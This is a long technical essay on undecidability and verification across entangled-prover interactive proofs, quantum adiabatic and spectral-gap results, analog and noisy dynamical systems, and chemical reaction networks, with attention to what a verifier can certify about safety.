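In the class MIP*, the two provers also share entangled particles. Measuring these particles can give results more strongly correlated than any plan agreed in advance would allow, although the particles cannot carry messages. In one simple game, entanglement lets the provers win about 85% of the time, compared with at most 75% without it.

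Ji and colleagues proved that MIP* equals RE. Their verifier is an ordinary computer with a source of random bits. Given any Turing machine M, it can quickly construct a one-round game that the provers have a strategy to win every time if M halts, but that no strategy wins with probability above one half if M never halts. By playing repeatedly, the verifier can confirm that M halts with very little chance of error, even if M would run for longer than the age of the universe.

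The construction begins with a series of games. The provers can always win game n if M halts within n steps, and can win at most half the time otherwise. A compression procedure turns game 2ⁿ into a game that takes the verifier only about as much work as game n, and preserves the difference between the two cases. To save the verifier work, the provers generate the long questions themselves by measuring their entangled particles, and the verifier uses short tests to check that they measured correctly. Compressing repeatedly covers longer and longer running times, and a self-referential construction produces a single game that covers all of them.

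MIP* contains nothing beyond RE, because an ordinary computer can search through the provers' possible strategies at increasing levels of entanglement and precision, and will find a good enough strategy if one exists. *The Connes Embedding Problem* reports that the class stays the same if the verifier is quantum.

Entangled provers can convince a verifier that a program causes harm on some input, because that claim is in RE. They cannot confirm the safety of every safe program, because the claim that a program never causes harm is in coRE but not in RE. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) overstates the result when it describes provers who convince a verifier "whether or not a given Turing machine halts", since the protocol covers only machines that do halt.

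### A different model of entanglement

In MIP*, each prover measures its own separate part of a shared system. Some formulations of quantum field theory use a more general model, in which both provers measure one joint system and the order of their measurements must not matter. The two models agree for finite-dimensional systems but can differ for infinite-dimensional ones. Lin (2025) proved in *MIP^co = coRE* that the more general model gives exactly the class coRE. Provers of this kind could convince a verifier that a program never halts. They could therefore also convince it that a program never causes harm on any input.

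Lin uses essentially the same compression procedure in both models. The results differ because different searches are available. In the general model, a known algorithm calculates ever tighter upper limits on the provers' chance of winning. Call this algorithm A. It stops if the chance is below one half, and runs forever if the provers can win with probability 1. Given a Turing machine M, one can define a series of games, where game n is the result of this procedure:

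1. Run M for n steps. If it halts, output a game that the provers always lose.
2. Otherwise, run A on game 1 for n steps. If A stops, output a game that the provers always win.
3. Otherwise, output the compressed version of game n + 1.

Compression allows game n to be written down without first working out game n + 1, and a compressed game is winnable exactly when the original is. Suppose A stopped on game 1 before M halted. Then some game n would be winnable, and so would every earlier game, including game 1. But A stops only if game 1 is unwinnable, so A cannot stop before M halts. If M halts, some game is unwinnable, and so is every earlier game, including game 1. If M never halts, A never stops, so game 1 is winnable. This is another diagonal argument, because step 2 does the opposite of what A finds.

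In an intermediate model, each prover has a separate system, but the systems may be infinite-dimensional. Douglas and Mghirbi (2026), in *A trace costs one quantifier*, ask whether a given game has a strategy that wins with probability exactly 1. This question is as hard as halting with finite-dimensional systems, and as hard as confirming that a program runs forever in Lin's model. In the intermediate model it is Σ₂-complete, so even a halting oracle could not decide it. As with quantum automata, it matters whether a strategy reaches probability 1 or only approaches it.

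### Why these proofs do not provide a usable verifier

Both results assume provers with unlimited computing power. Suppose instead that the provers were real machines that a Turing machine could simulate, and that they could win Lin's game for every program that never halts. A Turing machine could then confirm every such program by simulating the exchange and calculating the provers' chance of winning. This would put "never halts" in RE, which is impossible.

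Provers with ordinary entanglement could try to play Lin's game. They never do better than provers in the more general model, so they could not make a false claim of safety likely to succeed. But even honest provers of this kind could not win reliably for some safe programs, because otherwise a search through their strategies would confirm every safe program.

In the MIP* protocol, honest provers have a winning strategy whenever M halts. But to use it they must first find out that M halts, and the entanglement they need grows with M's running time, which no algorithm can bound in advance. The protocol is also less useful to a developer, because running an unsafe program on enough inputs would eventually reveal the harm anyway.

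Other obstacles would remain even with powerful provers. Lin notes that a known game for distinguishing the two models of entanglement has about 10²⁰ possible questions and answers. *XOR Games at Full Tilt* (2026) shows that much simpler games are also RE-complete, but its proof relies on a difference of less than 10⁻⁸ between winning probabilities, which a verifier would have to play quadrillions of rounds to measure. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Dichotomy for MIP\*, in the Presence of Unital Noise* that some kinds of noise in the entanglement reduce the class from RE to NEXP, though others leave it at RE.

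### Kieu's algorithm for an undecidable problem

Hilbert's tenth problem is to determine whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. It is equivalent to the halting problem, so no Turing machine can decide it for every equation. In *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* (2003), Tien Kieu claims that a single quantum procedure, outside the usual model of gates and qubits, could do so in a finite time with finite resources.

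For the equation x² − 2y² = 1, the procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. Take a quantum system with one basis state for every pair (x, y) of non-negative whole numbers.
2. Prepare the system in its lowest-energy state under some simple arrangement of forces.
3. Slowly change the forces until the state (x, y) has energy (x² − 2y² − 1)².
4. Measure the system.

A system that changes slowly enough is very likely to end in its lowest-energy state, by the adiabatic theorem. The energy of that state is zero exactly when the equation has a solution. Here it is zero because the equation has solutions, such as x = 3 and y = 2.

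If the measurement finds a solution, anyone can check it by arithmetic. If it finds a state with positive energy, the equation may have no solution, or the change may have been too fast. The time required depends on the gaps between the system's energy levels during the change, and nobody knows how to bound those gaps in advance for every equation. Kieu proposes repeating the process and recognising the lowest-energy state by how often it appears. Kieu offers a proof of this criterion for systems with two states and argues that it extends to systems with infinitely many.

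Warren Smith published counterexamples to Kieu's plan, and Andrew Hodges questioned whether quantum computing could solve such problems. Kieu responded to Smith in *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities* and to Hodges in *Reply to Andrew Hodges*. Stannett concluded in *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) that "the jury is out".

Simulation gives a more general reason to doubt the claim. In *Numerical simulations of a quantum algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem*, Kieu simulates the process on an ordinary computer for some very simple equations. If a computer could simulate it to any required accuracy for every equation, it could also apply Kieu's criterion to the results and decide Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible. *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes* allows a small probability of error, but the computer could still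 decide the problem by calculating which answer was more likely. So either the criterion fails for some equations, or the physical process does something that no computer can approximate. Smith's counterexamples suggest that the criterion fails, and Kieu has not shown that the process is impossible to approximate.

### The spectral gap

Questions about energy levels can also be undecidable without the energy levels providing a way to answer them. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that the spectral gap problem is undecidable. The problem concerns an infinite two-dimensional grid of particles that all interact with their neighbours according to the same rules. The task is to determine from those rules whether there is a gap between the grid's lowest energy and the energies above it. The proof encodes the run of a Turing machine in the lowest-energy state, so whether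 there is a gap depends on whether the machine halts.

A physicist could not use such a material to solve the halting problem, because every real sample is finite. An algorithm can calculate the energy levels of any finite sample, but the behaviour may change at some larger size, and no algorithm can determine that size in general.

### Evolutions that quantum theory does not forbid

Quantum theory requires a closed system to evolve by a unitary operation, but this rule alone does not determine which unitary operations are physically possible. Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that some unitary operations are uncomputable. One example acts on a system that holds a whole number i and a bit b. It leaves i unchanged and flips b exactly when the ith Turing machine halts. This operation is unitary because it only rearranges the basis states, and applying it twice restores the original state.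 Anyone who could make a system evolve this way could set b to 0, wait, and read off whether the ith machine halts.

Nielsen conjectured that the physical Church–Turing thesis is true and that quantum theory needs extra restrictions. Timpson doubts this, arguing that when a well-confirmed theory says a process is possible, the theory should normally outweigh a less specific generalisation. But experiments have confirmed quantum theory for particular particles and forces, and nobody has found particles or forces that would produce Nielsen's operation. The theory's success is therefore little evidence that anyone could build a device to perform it.

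Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek looked for physical principles that would exclude it in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*. They built on a theorem that Robin Gandy had proved for classical machines. Their version of Gandy's theorem assumes that:

- The laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times.
- Any finite region can hold only a finite amount of information.
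- Information travels at a limited speed.
- At the start, all of space outside some finite region is in a fixed resting state.

If space is divided into equal cells, the second assumption implies that each cell has finitely many possible states, and the third implies that its next state depends only on nearby cells. The first assumption means that the same rule applies to every cell, and this rule can be written as a table because it covers finitely many cases. Only finitely many cells are active at any time, so a Turing machine can apply the table to each of them and calculate the system's whole future.

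Even one qubit has infinitely many possible states, so Arrighi and Dowek require each cell to have a finite number of dimensions, which limits a measurement to finitely many possible results. They also require the evolution to be unitary and restrict the amplitudes to a set of numbers that a computer can handle exactly. Arrighi had already proved with Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner that such an evolution can be broken down into identical local operations, which a Turing machine can simulate.

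Nielsen's operation cannot satisfy these conditions. If a single cell stores i, that cell needs infinitely many dimensions. If the digits of i occupy many cells, whether b flips in a single step can depend on digits arbitrarily far away. The operation cannot be built from many local steps either, because a Turing machine could then simulate those steps and solve the halting problem.

Arrighi and Dowek show that the result fails if any one of their assumptions is dropped. For example, if the laws could change over time, they might flip a bit at step i exactly when the ith Turing machine halts. If a gate's amplitudes could be uncomputable numbers, one could estimate those numbers by preparing and measuring many qubits in the same way, despite the bound on what a single qubit can reveal. If the evolution could be random instead of unitary, the coin tosses of two distant cells might be correlated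 exactly when the distance between them was the number of a machine that halts, even though each cell's results would look normal on their own.

The theorem therefore replaces a general claim about computability with more specific claims about physics. The most doubtful claim is that a finite region of space holds only finite information. In standard quantum mechanics, the state space of a single particle moving along a line has infinitely many dimensions, and Arrighi and Dowek ask whether their assumption is compatible with modern physics.

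## Analog computers, exact numbers and noise

An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities that vary continuously, such as a voltage or the angle of a shaft. Siegelmann claims that analog neural networks are more powerful than any Turing machine. This claim depends on such a quantity having an exact value and on the network being able to use all its digits.

### Networks with rational and real weights

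In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent neural networks, whose units feed their outputs back into one another at every step. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a function σ to the sum. This function leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns lower values into 0 and higher values into 1.

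The computational power of such a network depends on which numbers it may use as weights. Bournez and Pouly (2018) state in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* that a network with integer weights is equivalent to a finite automaton. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with rational weights compute exactly what Turing machines compute.

A finite network can simulate an unlimited tape because it can store a whole string of bits in one number. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a code in base 4, writing the digit 1 for each 0 in the string and the digit 3 for each 1. If q is the code for a string, two units are enough to take it apart:

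- σ(4q − 2) is the first bit, b.
- σ(4q − 2b − 1) is the code for the rest of the string.

For example, the string 101 has the code 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Here 4q − 2 is about 1.44, so σ gives 1, the first bit. The second formula gives 7/16, which is the code for 01. The code for a string that starts with 0 is at most 1/2, and the code for one that starts with 1 is at least 3/4, so the network can read a bit without having to distinguish two almost equal numbers. Two such numbers can store a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the head.

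### One weight that holds the answers

The network can decide the halting problem if one of its weights can be any real number, even if all the others are rational. That weight, w, can encode an infinite string whose nth bit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts on a blank tape and 0 if it does not. Given n, the network removes the first n − 1 bits of w and reads the next one.

The same method lets a network with real weights decide any language, meaning any set of strings, in exponential time, though each language needs its own weight. If all possible inputs are listed in order of length, the kth bit of the weight can record whether the kth input is in the language. There are about 2ⁿ⁺¹ binary strings of up to n bits, so the network may need exponentially many steps to reach the right bit.

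In polynomial time, these networks decide exactly the class P/poly. A problem is in P/poly if a Turing machine can solve it in polynomial time with the help of an "advice" string of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of a given length. The advice need not be computable, so P/poly includes some undecidable problems. One example is to decide, given a row of n ones as input, whether the nth Turing machine halts. There is only one such input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough. The networks can't decide anything outside P/poly in polynomial time, because a network's first t steps depend only on a number of digits of its weights proportional to t, and a Turing machine that receives those digits as advice can simulate it.

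### Davis's objection

The logician Martin Davis objected that these networks produce uncomputable answers only because someone has put uncomputable numbers into them. The weight w already contains every answer, and the network looks them up. A Turing machine with the same digits on a second tape could produce the same answers.

I take Davis to be right about what the theorem shows.

The network is an oracle machine whose oracle is the weight w. Programs that share w can therefore decide whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs that share w halt.

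Cabessa and Strozecki prove theorems that fit this reading. They measure the information in a weight by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs its digits. They show that networks whose weights contain more information can solve more problems in polynomial time, which gives an infinite hierarchy of classes between P and P/poly. If a program can compute every digit of the weights, a Turing machine can solve every problem that the network can.

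Siegelmann and Sontag replied that the weight might occur in nature, because the quantities in chemistry and physics are continuous, so nobody would need to compute it. But it would have to be a suitable weight. If its digits were as random as coin tosses, it would almost certainly be uncomputable, yet Gerald Sacks proved in the 1960s that the probability of its enabling a Turing machine to decide halting is zero. Even if someone found a suitable weight, no finite number of tests could confirm that it was suitable.

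Reading the digits is a further obstacle. Bournez and Pouly describe work by Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and others on Turing machines that use a physical experiment as an oracle. One experiment weighs an unknown mass a against a test mass x on a scale. The scale takes longer to tip the closer the two masses are, and the time is proportional to 1/|x − a| or some power of it. Finding k binary digits of a requires test masses within about 2⁻ᵏ of it, so each extra digit at least doubles the wait. In polynomial time the machine reads only a logarithmic number of digits, which gives it much less power than P/poly.

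A biased coin has the same drawback. Its bias could encode halting answers, but estimating k binary digits takes about 4ᵏ tosses. (The result that coins add no new functions assumes that a program can compute the coin's bias.)

### Analog machines without hidden answers

Other analog models do not start with uncomputable numbers. In 1941 Claude Shannon described the general-purpose analog computer, a mathematical model of the differential analyser that Vannevar Bush had built at MIT ten years earlier. The model consists of units that supply constants, add, multiply and integrate. Wired together, these units solve a system of differential equations y′ = p(y), where p is a list of polynomials.

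For example, the equation y′ = 2 − y², starting from y = 0, computes √2. The variable y rises and levels off at √2, where its rate of change is zero. A second variable z, with z′ = −z and a starting value of 3, shrinks towards zero but always exceeds the remaining error in y. Anyone who reads z therefore knows how many digits of y to trust.

Bournez and Pouly report a theorem about machines that compute in this way, with one variable converging to the answer and another bounding the error. If the polynomials have rational coefficients, these machines compute all and only the real functions that a Turing machine can compute to any requested accuracy. The equivalence extends to efficiency if one measures an analog computation by the length of the curve its variables trace. Clock time is not a useful measure because one can rescale an equation to run at any speed, even infinitely fast.

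Bournez and Pouly suggest that when a model is more powerful than Turing machines, the result mainly shows what may need correcting in the model. In Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, that would be the exact real weight.

### Undecidable questions about simple maps

An analog system that computes nothing new can still be undecidable to verify. Consider a point with coordinates (l, q, r), each between 0 and 1, that jumps to a new position at every step. Let q stand for the state of a Turing machine. Let l and r code the tape, using the base-4 code described above, with r starting at the square under the head and l covering everything to its left. Suppose the machine has the rule "in state 1, reading 0, write 1, move right and enter state 2". Whenever q has the value for state 1 and r is at most 1/2, the point then moves as follows:

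- l becomes (l + 3)/4, which adds a 1 to the left part of the tape.
- r becomes 4r − 1, which removes the 0 from the right part.
- q becomes the value for state 2.

The other rules work in a similar way. Together they form a piecewise affine map, which divides the space into regions and, in each region, only multiplies by constants and adds. The point enters the region for the halting state exactly when the Turing machine halts. Reachability is therefore undecidable for these maps, including whether a system ever enters a forbidden region. This holds even for one fixed map that simulates a universal machine, if the starting point can vary.

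Every constant in the map is rational, so a digital computer can follow the point exactly for any number of steps. Reachability, like halting, is in RE, and the map solves no problem that a Turing machine can't.

Systems that change continuously can also simulate Turing machines. In *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, Bournez and Campagnolo (2009) describe a differential equation that keeps two copies of the state. In the first half of each time unit, it holds one copy still and pulls the other towards the next state. In the second half, the copies swap roles. A rounding function removes the small error left over. *Universal Computation and Other Capabilities of Hybrid and Continuous Dynamical Systems* shows that smooth differential equations in three dimensions can simulate every Turing machine. Piecewise affine maps need only two dimensions. As of 2018, it was still a well-known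 open problem whether reachability is decidable for these maps in one dimension (Bournez and Pouly, 2018).

All these simulations in a bounded space need great precision, because each square of tape takes up one base-4 digit. A machine that has used 1,000 squares depends on differences of about 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰², and no laboratory can control a voltage to 600 decimal places. Researchers in verification therefore came to suspect that undecidability never occurs in "realistic", "noisy" or "robust" systems, but whether they are right depends on how these words are defined.

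### A definition of robustness

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, define a perturbed run exactly. Let f be the function that maps each state of a system, within a bounded region of space, to the next state. For a noise level ε > 0, a perturbed run is any sequence of states in which each state after the first lies within ε of the state f produces from the previous one. The errors do not have to be random, so the definition covers the worst case.

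Asarin and Bouajjani say that y is reachable from x with arbitrarily small noise if, for every ε > 0, some run of the ε-perturbed system leads from x to y. A system is robust if, for all rational points x and y, y is reachable from x with arbitrarily small noise only when the exact run from x also reaches y. So if the exact run from x never reaches y, then for some ε > 0, which may depend on x and y, no perturbed run from x reaches y either.

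The map x → x on the interval from 0 to 1 is not robust. The exact system never moves, but with errors of up to ε it can drift from 0 to 1 in slightly more than 1/ε steps, however small ε is. So a system can fail to be robust even when it is trivial to decide which states it can reach.

The map x → x/2 shrinks errors. Starting from 0.5, it cannot reach 0.9 even with errors of up to 0.1 at every step. But it is not robust either, because the exact run from 0.5 approaches 0 without ever reaching it, while even the slightest noise can bring it to 0. As with quantum automata, the difficulty comes from a target that the system approaches but never reaches.

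### Why robustness makes reachability decidable

For a robust system, two searches running side by side settle whether y is reachable from x. One follows the exact run and stops if it arrives at y. The other looks for a proof that y is out of reach. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, construct the second search for computable maps that stretch distances by at most some factor L:

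1. Cover the space with finitely many cells of radius less than δ.
2. Draw an arrow from cell A to cell B if f takes the centre of A to within (L + 1)δ of some point in B. This allows for the size of cell A and for an error of up to δ.
3. Check whether the arrows lead from a cell containing x to a cell containing y. If they do not, y is unreachable even with errors of up to δ, and the search stops.
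4. Otherwise, halve δ and start again.

If y is unreachable at some positive noise level, a fine enough grid will show it. So in a robust system, one of the two searches must stop, which proves Asarin and Bouajjani's theorem that reachability is decidable for robust systems.

When the second search succeeds, it also produces a certificate, which is the set of all cells that the arrows reach from x. This set does not contain y, and no run that starts at x can leave it as long as the run's errors stay below δ. Another verifier can check the certificate one step at a time, without repeating the search.

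A search can find every violation of a safety property in ordinary programs, but it cannot confirm every safe program. With these analog systems, it can confirm every system that is safe with some margin for error, however small. I think this is the most useful result in the area for anyone who has to certify a controller.

 

A developer who accepts a gap between two noise levels does not need the system to be robust. Blanc and Bournez's proof implies that checking a single grid with cells of size δ always establishes either that y is unreachable with errors of up to δ, or that y is reachable at every noise level above (2L + 2)δ. If L is 2, the two levels differ by a factor of six. A developer who treats the second result as a failure will reject some systems that are safe at the actual noise level, but will never certify an unsafe one.

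### Noise alone is not enough

Asarin and Bouajjani prove that reachability can remain undecidable with arbitrarily small noise. The problem is in coRE, and it can be as hard as any question in coRE, including whether a program runs forever.

They show this first for Turing machines. In the base-4 code, the last digits represent the squares far from the head, so a small error in the number changes distant squares. Noise of level n can therefore rewrite any symbol more than n squares from the head, so a larger n means weaker noise. Given a machine M that uses more and more tape whenever it runs forever, we can build a machine M′ that imitates M but sounds an alarm if it reads the symbol #, which M never writes.

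If M halts, it visits only finitely many squares. Noise beyond those squares has no effect, so weak enough noise cannot set off the alarm. If M runs forever, it eventually travels past any distance n, where the noise may have written a #. The alarm can therefore go off under arbitrarily weak noise exactly when M never halts.

No algorithm can determine in general whether a given reachability question is robust. If the question is not robust, the exact system by definition never reaches y, and if it is robust, the two searches find the answer. An algorithm that detected robustness would therefore decide reachability for every piecewise affine map, which is impossible. A verifier can run the two searches without knowing whether either will stop, but it has no general rule for when to give up. This matters little to a developer in practice, because a system with no margin is safe only if its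 errors are exactly zero, and nobody should deploy such a system.

Other definitions of robustness lead to different answers. Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin studied hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete switches. They required a system that accepts one trajectory to accept all sufficiently similar ones. Bournez and Campagnolo report that the main verification problems remained undecidable under this requirement. Eugene Asarin and Pieter Collins studied Turing machines exposed to random noise instead of worst-case noise. As the noise level tends to zero, the resulting questions are as hard as any in the class Π₂, so even an oracle for the halting problem could not decide them all.

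### How much a noisy system can remember

Those results concern arbitrarily small noise, but a real device has a noise level that its builder cannot reduce to zero. In *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) ask how much information survives such noise. They define a system's memory as the largest number of bits about its present state that its next state can preserve.

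If each step adds a random error to a variable between 0 and 1, and the error is spread evenly over an interval of width ε, then values much closer together than ε become indistinguishable after one step. The variable therefore has about 1/ε distinguishable values and carries about log₂(1/ε) bits. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰, or roughly a thousandth, that is 1,024 values, or 10 bits. The shape of the noise matters only a little. Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹⁰ gives about 8 bits by the same calculation.

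A thousand such variables carry about 10,000 bits if their noise is independent. If the same error affected two variables, their difference would stay exact and could carry unlimited information. Reducing noise is an inefficient way to gain memory, because going from 10 to 20 bits per variable requires cutting the noise from a thousandth to a millionth.

Noise stops the network from using the halting weight w to solve the halting problem. If noise of about 2⁻¹⁰ blurs the units that read w, the network can recover only about five base-4 digits, enough for the first five Turing machines. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved, as Bournez and Campagnolo describe, that with bounded noise a large class of analog networks can recognise only what a finite automaton can. With Gaussian noise these networks recognise even less, because the noise gradually erases the effect of earlier input, so their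 answers can depend only on the last few symbols.

### The space-bounded Church–Turing thesis

Braverman and his co-authors use this definition of memory to derive a new version of the physical Church–Turing thesis. Under this version, a physical system with s bits of memory can perform only computations that a Turing machine could perform with tape polynomial in s, even if the system runs forever. They expect it to hold for quantum systems too, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one with at most a quadratic increase in memory.

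The thesis is a postulate about physics. In a companion paper, *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2018) concede that an artificial construction can easily falsify a concrete form of it, and they defend it only for physically relevant systems. If it holds, the thousand variables above amount to a machine with about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, distinguishable states. Questions about such a machine are decidable, though it has far too many states to check one by one.

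For some noisy systems the mathematics is settled. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, compare two kinds of unpredictability. Chaos prevents forecasters from saying whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can still give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for 1 September. In an exact system that simulates a Turing machine, even such long-run statistics can be uncomputable.

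Random noise makes a system's long-run behaviour computable again. The proof covers computable systems whose states form a compact set, which means that finitely many regions of any given size can cover it. The algorithm computes the share of time a system spends in each region in the long run. Suppose a system moves from a safe region to an unsafe one with probability 1/1000 per step, and back with probability 1/10. In the long run the moves in both directions must balance, so the system spends 1/101 of its time in the unsafe region. Other systems may have several long-run patterns, depending on where they start. Noise keeps these patterns well apart, so there are only finitely many, and an exhaustive search finds them all.

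With Gaussian noise and a sufficiently smooth, easily computed map, calculating the statistics to n binary digits also takes little memory, an amount polynomial in log(1/ε) and log n. The companion paper shows that this is close to the best possible by constructing a noisy map on the interval from 0 to 1 that simulates a Turing machine with about log(1/ε) bits of memory. The point spends more than a third of its time in the upper half of the interval if the machine accepts its input, and almost none otherwise, so predicting the map's statistics is as hard as predicting whether the machine accepts.

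Gaussian noise also makes it impossible to guarantee that a system will never enter a forbidden region of positive size. The noise can carry the system from any state to any such region in a single step, though perhaps with a minute probability, so the system will eventually enter it. A developer has to ask instead how likely a violation is before some deadline, which an algorithm can calculate to any accuracy by following the probabilities step by step. The long-run share of time the system spends in the region is a poor substitute for this probability where harm is irreversible, because a single visit may be enough to cause such harm.

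### Precision as memory

Decidable questions vary in how hard they are to answer. Blanc and Bournez call a system polynomially robust if noise of 2^−q(n), for some polynomial q, does not change whether it can reach y from x whenever x and y have descriptions of at most n bits. They prove that reachability is then in PSPACE, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. The proof requires that the system's map be computable in polynomial time, stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and act on a closed box.

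The proof again divides the space into exponentially many cells, but naming one cell takes only polynomially many bits. To check whether arrows lead from cell A to cell B within 2ᵗ steps, an algorithm can try every cell C as a halfway point, checking the first half of the route and then reusing the same memory to check the second. It needs to store only one halfway cell for each level of halving, rather than the whole grid.

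For the thousand variables with 10 bits each, a cell's name takes 10,000 bits, and there are at most 10,000 levels. The algorithm therefore needs roughly 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) of memory, which would fit on a phone, but it could take more than 10³⁰¹⁰ steps to run.

Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves that reachability for robust systems is PSPACE-complete under some further conditions, so no essentially easier method exists. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into a reachability question of this kind, so a polynomial-time verifier for all these systems would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, which few researchers think possible. Blanc proves corresponding results for systems with real-valued inputs, in both discrete and continuous time.

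### Unbounded systems and growing memory

The results about noise depend on the space being bounded. Bournez and Campagnolo describe a system of polynomial differential equations, found by Campagnolo with Daniel Graça and Jorge Buescu, that simulates any Turing machine correctly despite small errors at every step. The system represents the tape by whole numbers, and because neighbouring whole numbers are always 1 apart, rounding can remove an error before it grows. Reachability for such systems is undecidable even though they tolerate noise.

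However, the numbers become enormous. A tape of 1,000 binary squares corresponds to a whole number of up to about 10³⁰¹, and a circuit that represented it at one volt per unit would need that many volts. Analog variables of unlimited size are as unrealistic as variables of unlimited precision.

A more realistic way to escape the bound is to add more variables. Every digital computer is an analog system of this kind, since its circuits keep pushing voltages back towards the values that stand for 0 and 1. In their paper on noise, Braverman and colleagues give an ordinary computer as an example of a robust system that could simulate any Turing machine if it had unlimited storage. But unlimited storage means infinitely many variables. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that no system with a fixed, finite number of variables shows uncomputable behaviour that survives noise. The differential equations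 just described have a fixed number of variables, so the conjecture is plausible only for systems whose variables stay within a finite range.

Adding storage can also compensate for random errors. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability 1/1000, independently of the others, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only about three times in a million. Longer computations need more copies, but the number grows slowly. Peter Gács proved that an infinite row of simple cells can carry out any computation reliably even if each cell has some small fixed probability of failing at each step. Noise therefore does not rule out undecidable behaviour in a system that can keep adding parts.

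The space-bounded thesis applies only to closed systems, so a verifier has to count everything a system can use as memory. An AI agent running on a noisy analog chip might have 10,000 bits of memory on the chip. If it can also write notes to outside storage and read them back, that storage counts too. If the agent can keep acquiring more storage, its memory has no fixed limit, so the thesis no longer bounds its behaviour.

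## Chemical and biological computers

A chemical solution can store whole numbers as counts of each kind of molecule it contains. These counts have no fixed limit if reactions keep producing molecules, so the solution's memory can grow without any new parts. Theorems establish which questions about such systems are decidable, and the results differ sharply between questions about what can happen and questions about what is likely to happen.

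### Reaction networks

A chemical reaction network consists of finitely many chemical species and finitely many reactions among them. Its state is a list of the number of molecules of each species. A reaction can occur whenever the solution contains the molecules it needs, and it replaces the ones it uses up with its products. Cummings, Doty and Soloveichik, in *Probability 1 computation with chemical reaction networks*, give an example with one species, Y, and three reactions:

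- ∅ → Y: a molecule of Y enters from outside, at rate 1.
- Y → ∅: a molecule of Y disappears, at rate 1.
- Y → 2Y: a molecule of Y becomes two, at rate 2.

Each Y molecule is twice as likely to double as to disappear, so the number of Y molecules tends to grow. However many there are, they could all disappear, but once there are 20, the chance of this ever happening is below one in a million.

The model leaves out the fuel and raw materials that a reaction like Y → 2Y would need, and it assumes the solution is always well stirred. People can still build the networks it describes, and *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks* (Brijder, 2018) explains a method for implementing any of them with strands of DNA.

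### What can happen

Suppose one of the species is a toxin. An algorithm found by Richard Karp and Raymond Miller in 1969 can decide, for every network and starting state, whether the toxin can ever appear. As Cook, Soloveichik and colleagues (2009) explain in *Programmability of Chemical Reaction Networks*, the algorithm follows every possible sequence of reactions and compares each new state with the earlier states in the same sequence:

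1. If the new state is identical to an earlier one, the algorithm stops following that sequence.
2. If the new state has at least as many molecules of every species as an earlier one, and more of some species, the same reactions could occur again and again. The algorithm marks the species that increased as unlimited and continues.

In the three-reaction example, the search marks Y as unlimited when the count of Y rises from one to two. Every sequence eventually reaches a repeated state, runs out of possible reactions or gains another unlimited species, so the search always ends. If it ends without finding the toxin, the network cannot produce it.

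This verifier is sound and complete, which no verifier for arbitrary programs can be. It works because a reaction network cannot detect that a species is absent. Extra molecules never prevent a reaction, so any sequence of reactions possible in one state is still possible when molecules are added.

It is much harder to decide whether a network can ever reach one exact mixture, such as three molecules of A and nothing else. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that this question is decidable. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019), by Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz, gave an upper limit on the time required, and Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, proved that no algorithm can do essentially better. Leroux proved the same lower limit independently. (A vector addition system is the same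 model in different notation.)

"Ackermann-complete" refers to a sequence of functions. The first is F₁(n) = 2n, and each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from 1. So F₂(n) is 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function takes the nth function at n. Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and its fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos. The time needed to decide reachability can grow this fast as networks get larger. For a fixed number of species, a single function in the sequence bounds the time, but *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) reports that a significant gap remains between the known upper and lower bounds.

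The network cannot detect that a species is absent, so the proof of hardness uses the exact target to make up for this. Suppose the count of a species C should be zero at some point in a computation. C has a partner species C′, and the network keeps the sum of their counts at a fixed number M. To test whether the count of C is zero, the network converts molecules of C′ into C and then molecules of C back into C′. Each conversion uses up one molecule of a third species, called the budget.

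A test can use at most 2M budget molecules, and it uses that many only if C was at zero both before and after the test. The network starts with exactly 2M budget molecules for each test, so it can reach a target mixture containing none only if C was at zero every time. Czerwiński and Orlikowski use six counters for each function in the sequence, so 18 counters allow M to be as large as a tower of twos.

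Restricting the reactions makes reachability easier to decide. If no reaction increases the total number of molecules, an algorithm needs only polynomial memory, as Alaniz, Fu and colleagues (2022) note in *Reachability in Restricted Chemical Reaction Networks*. If every reaction consists of two molecules meeting and both vanishing, an algorithm needs only polynomial time.

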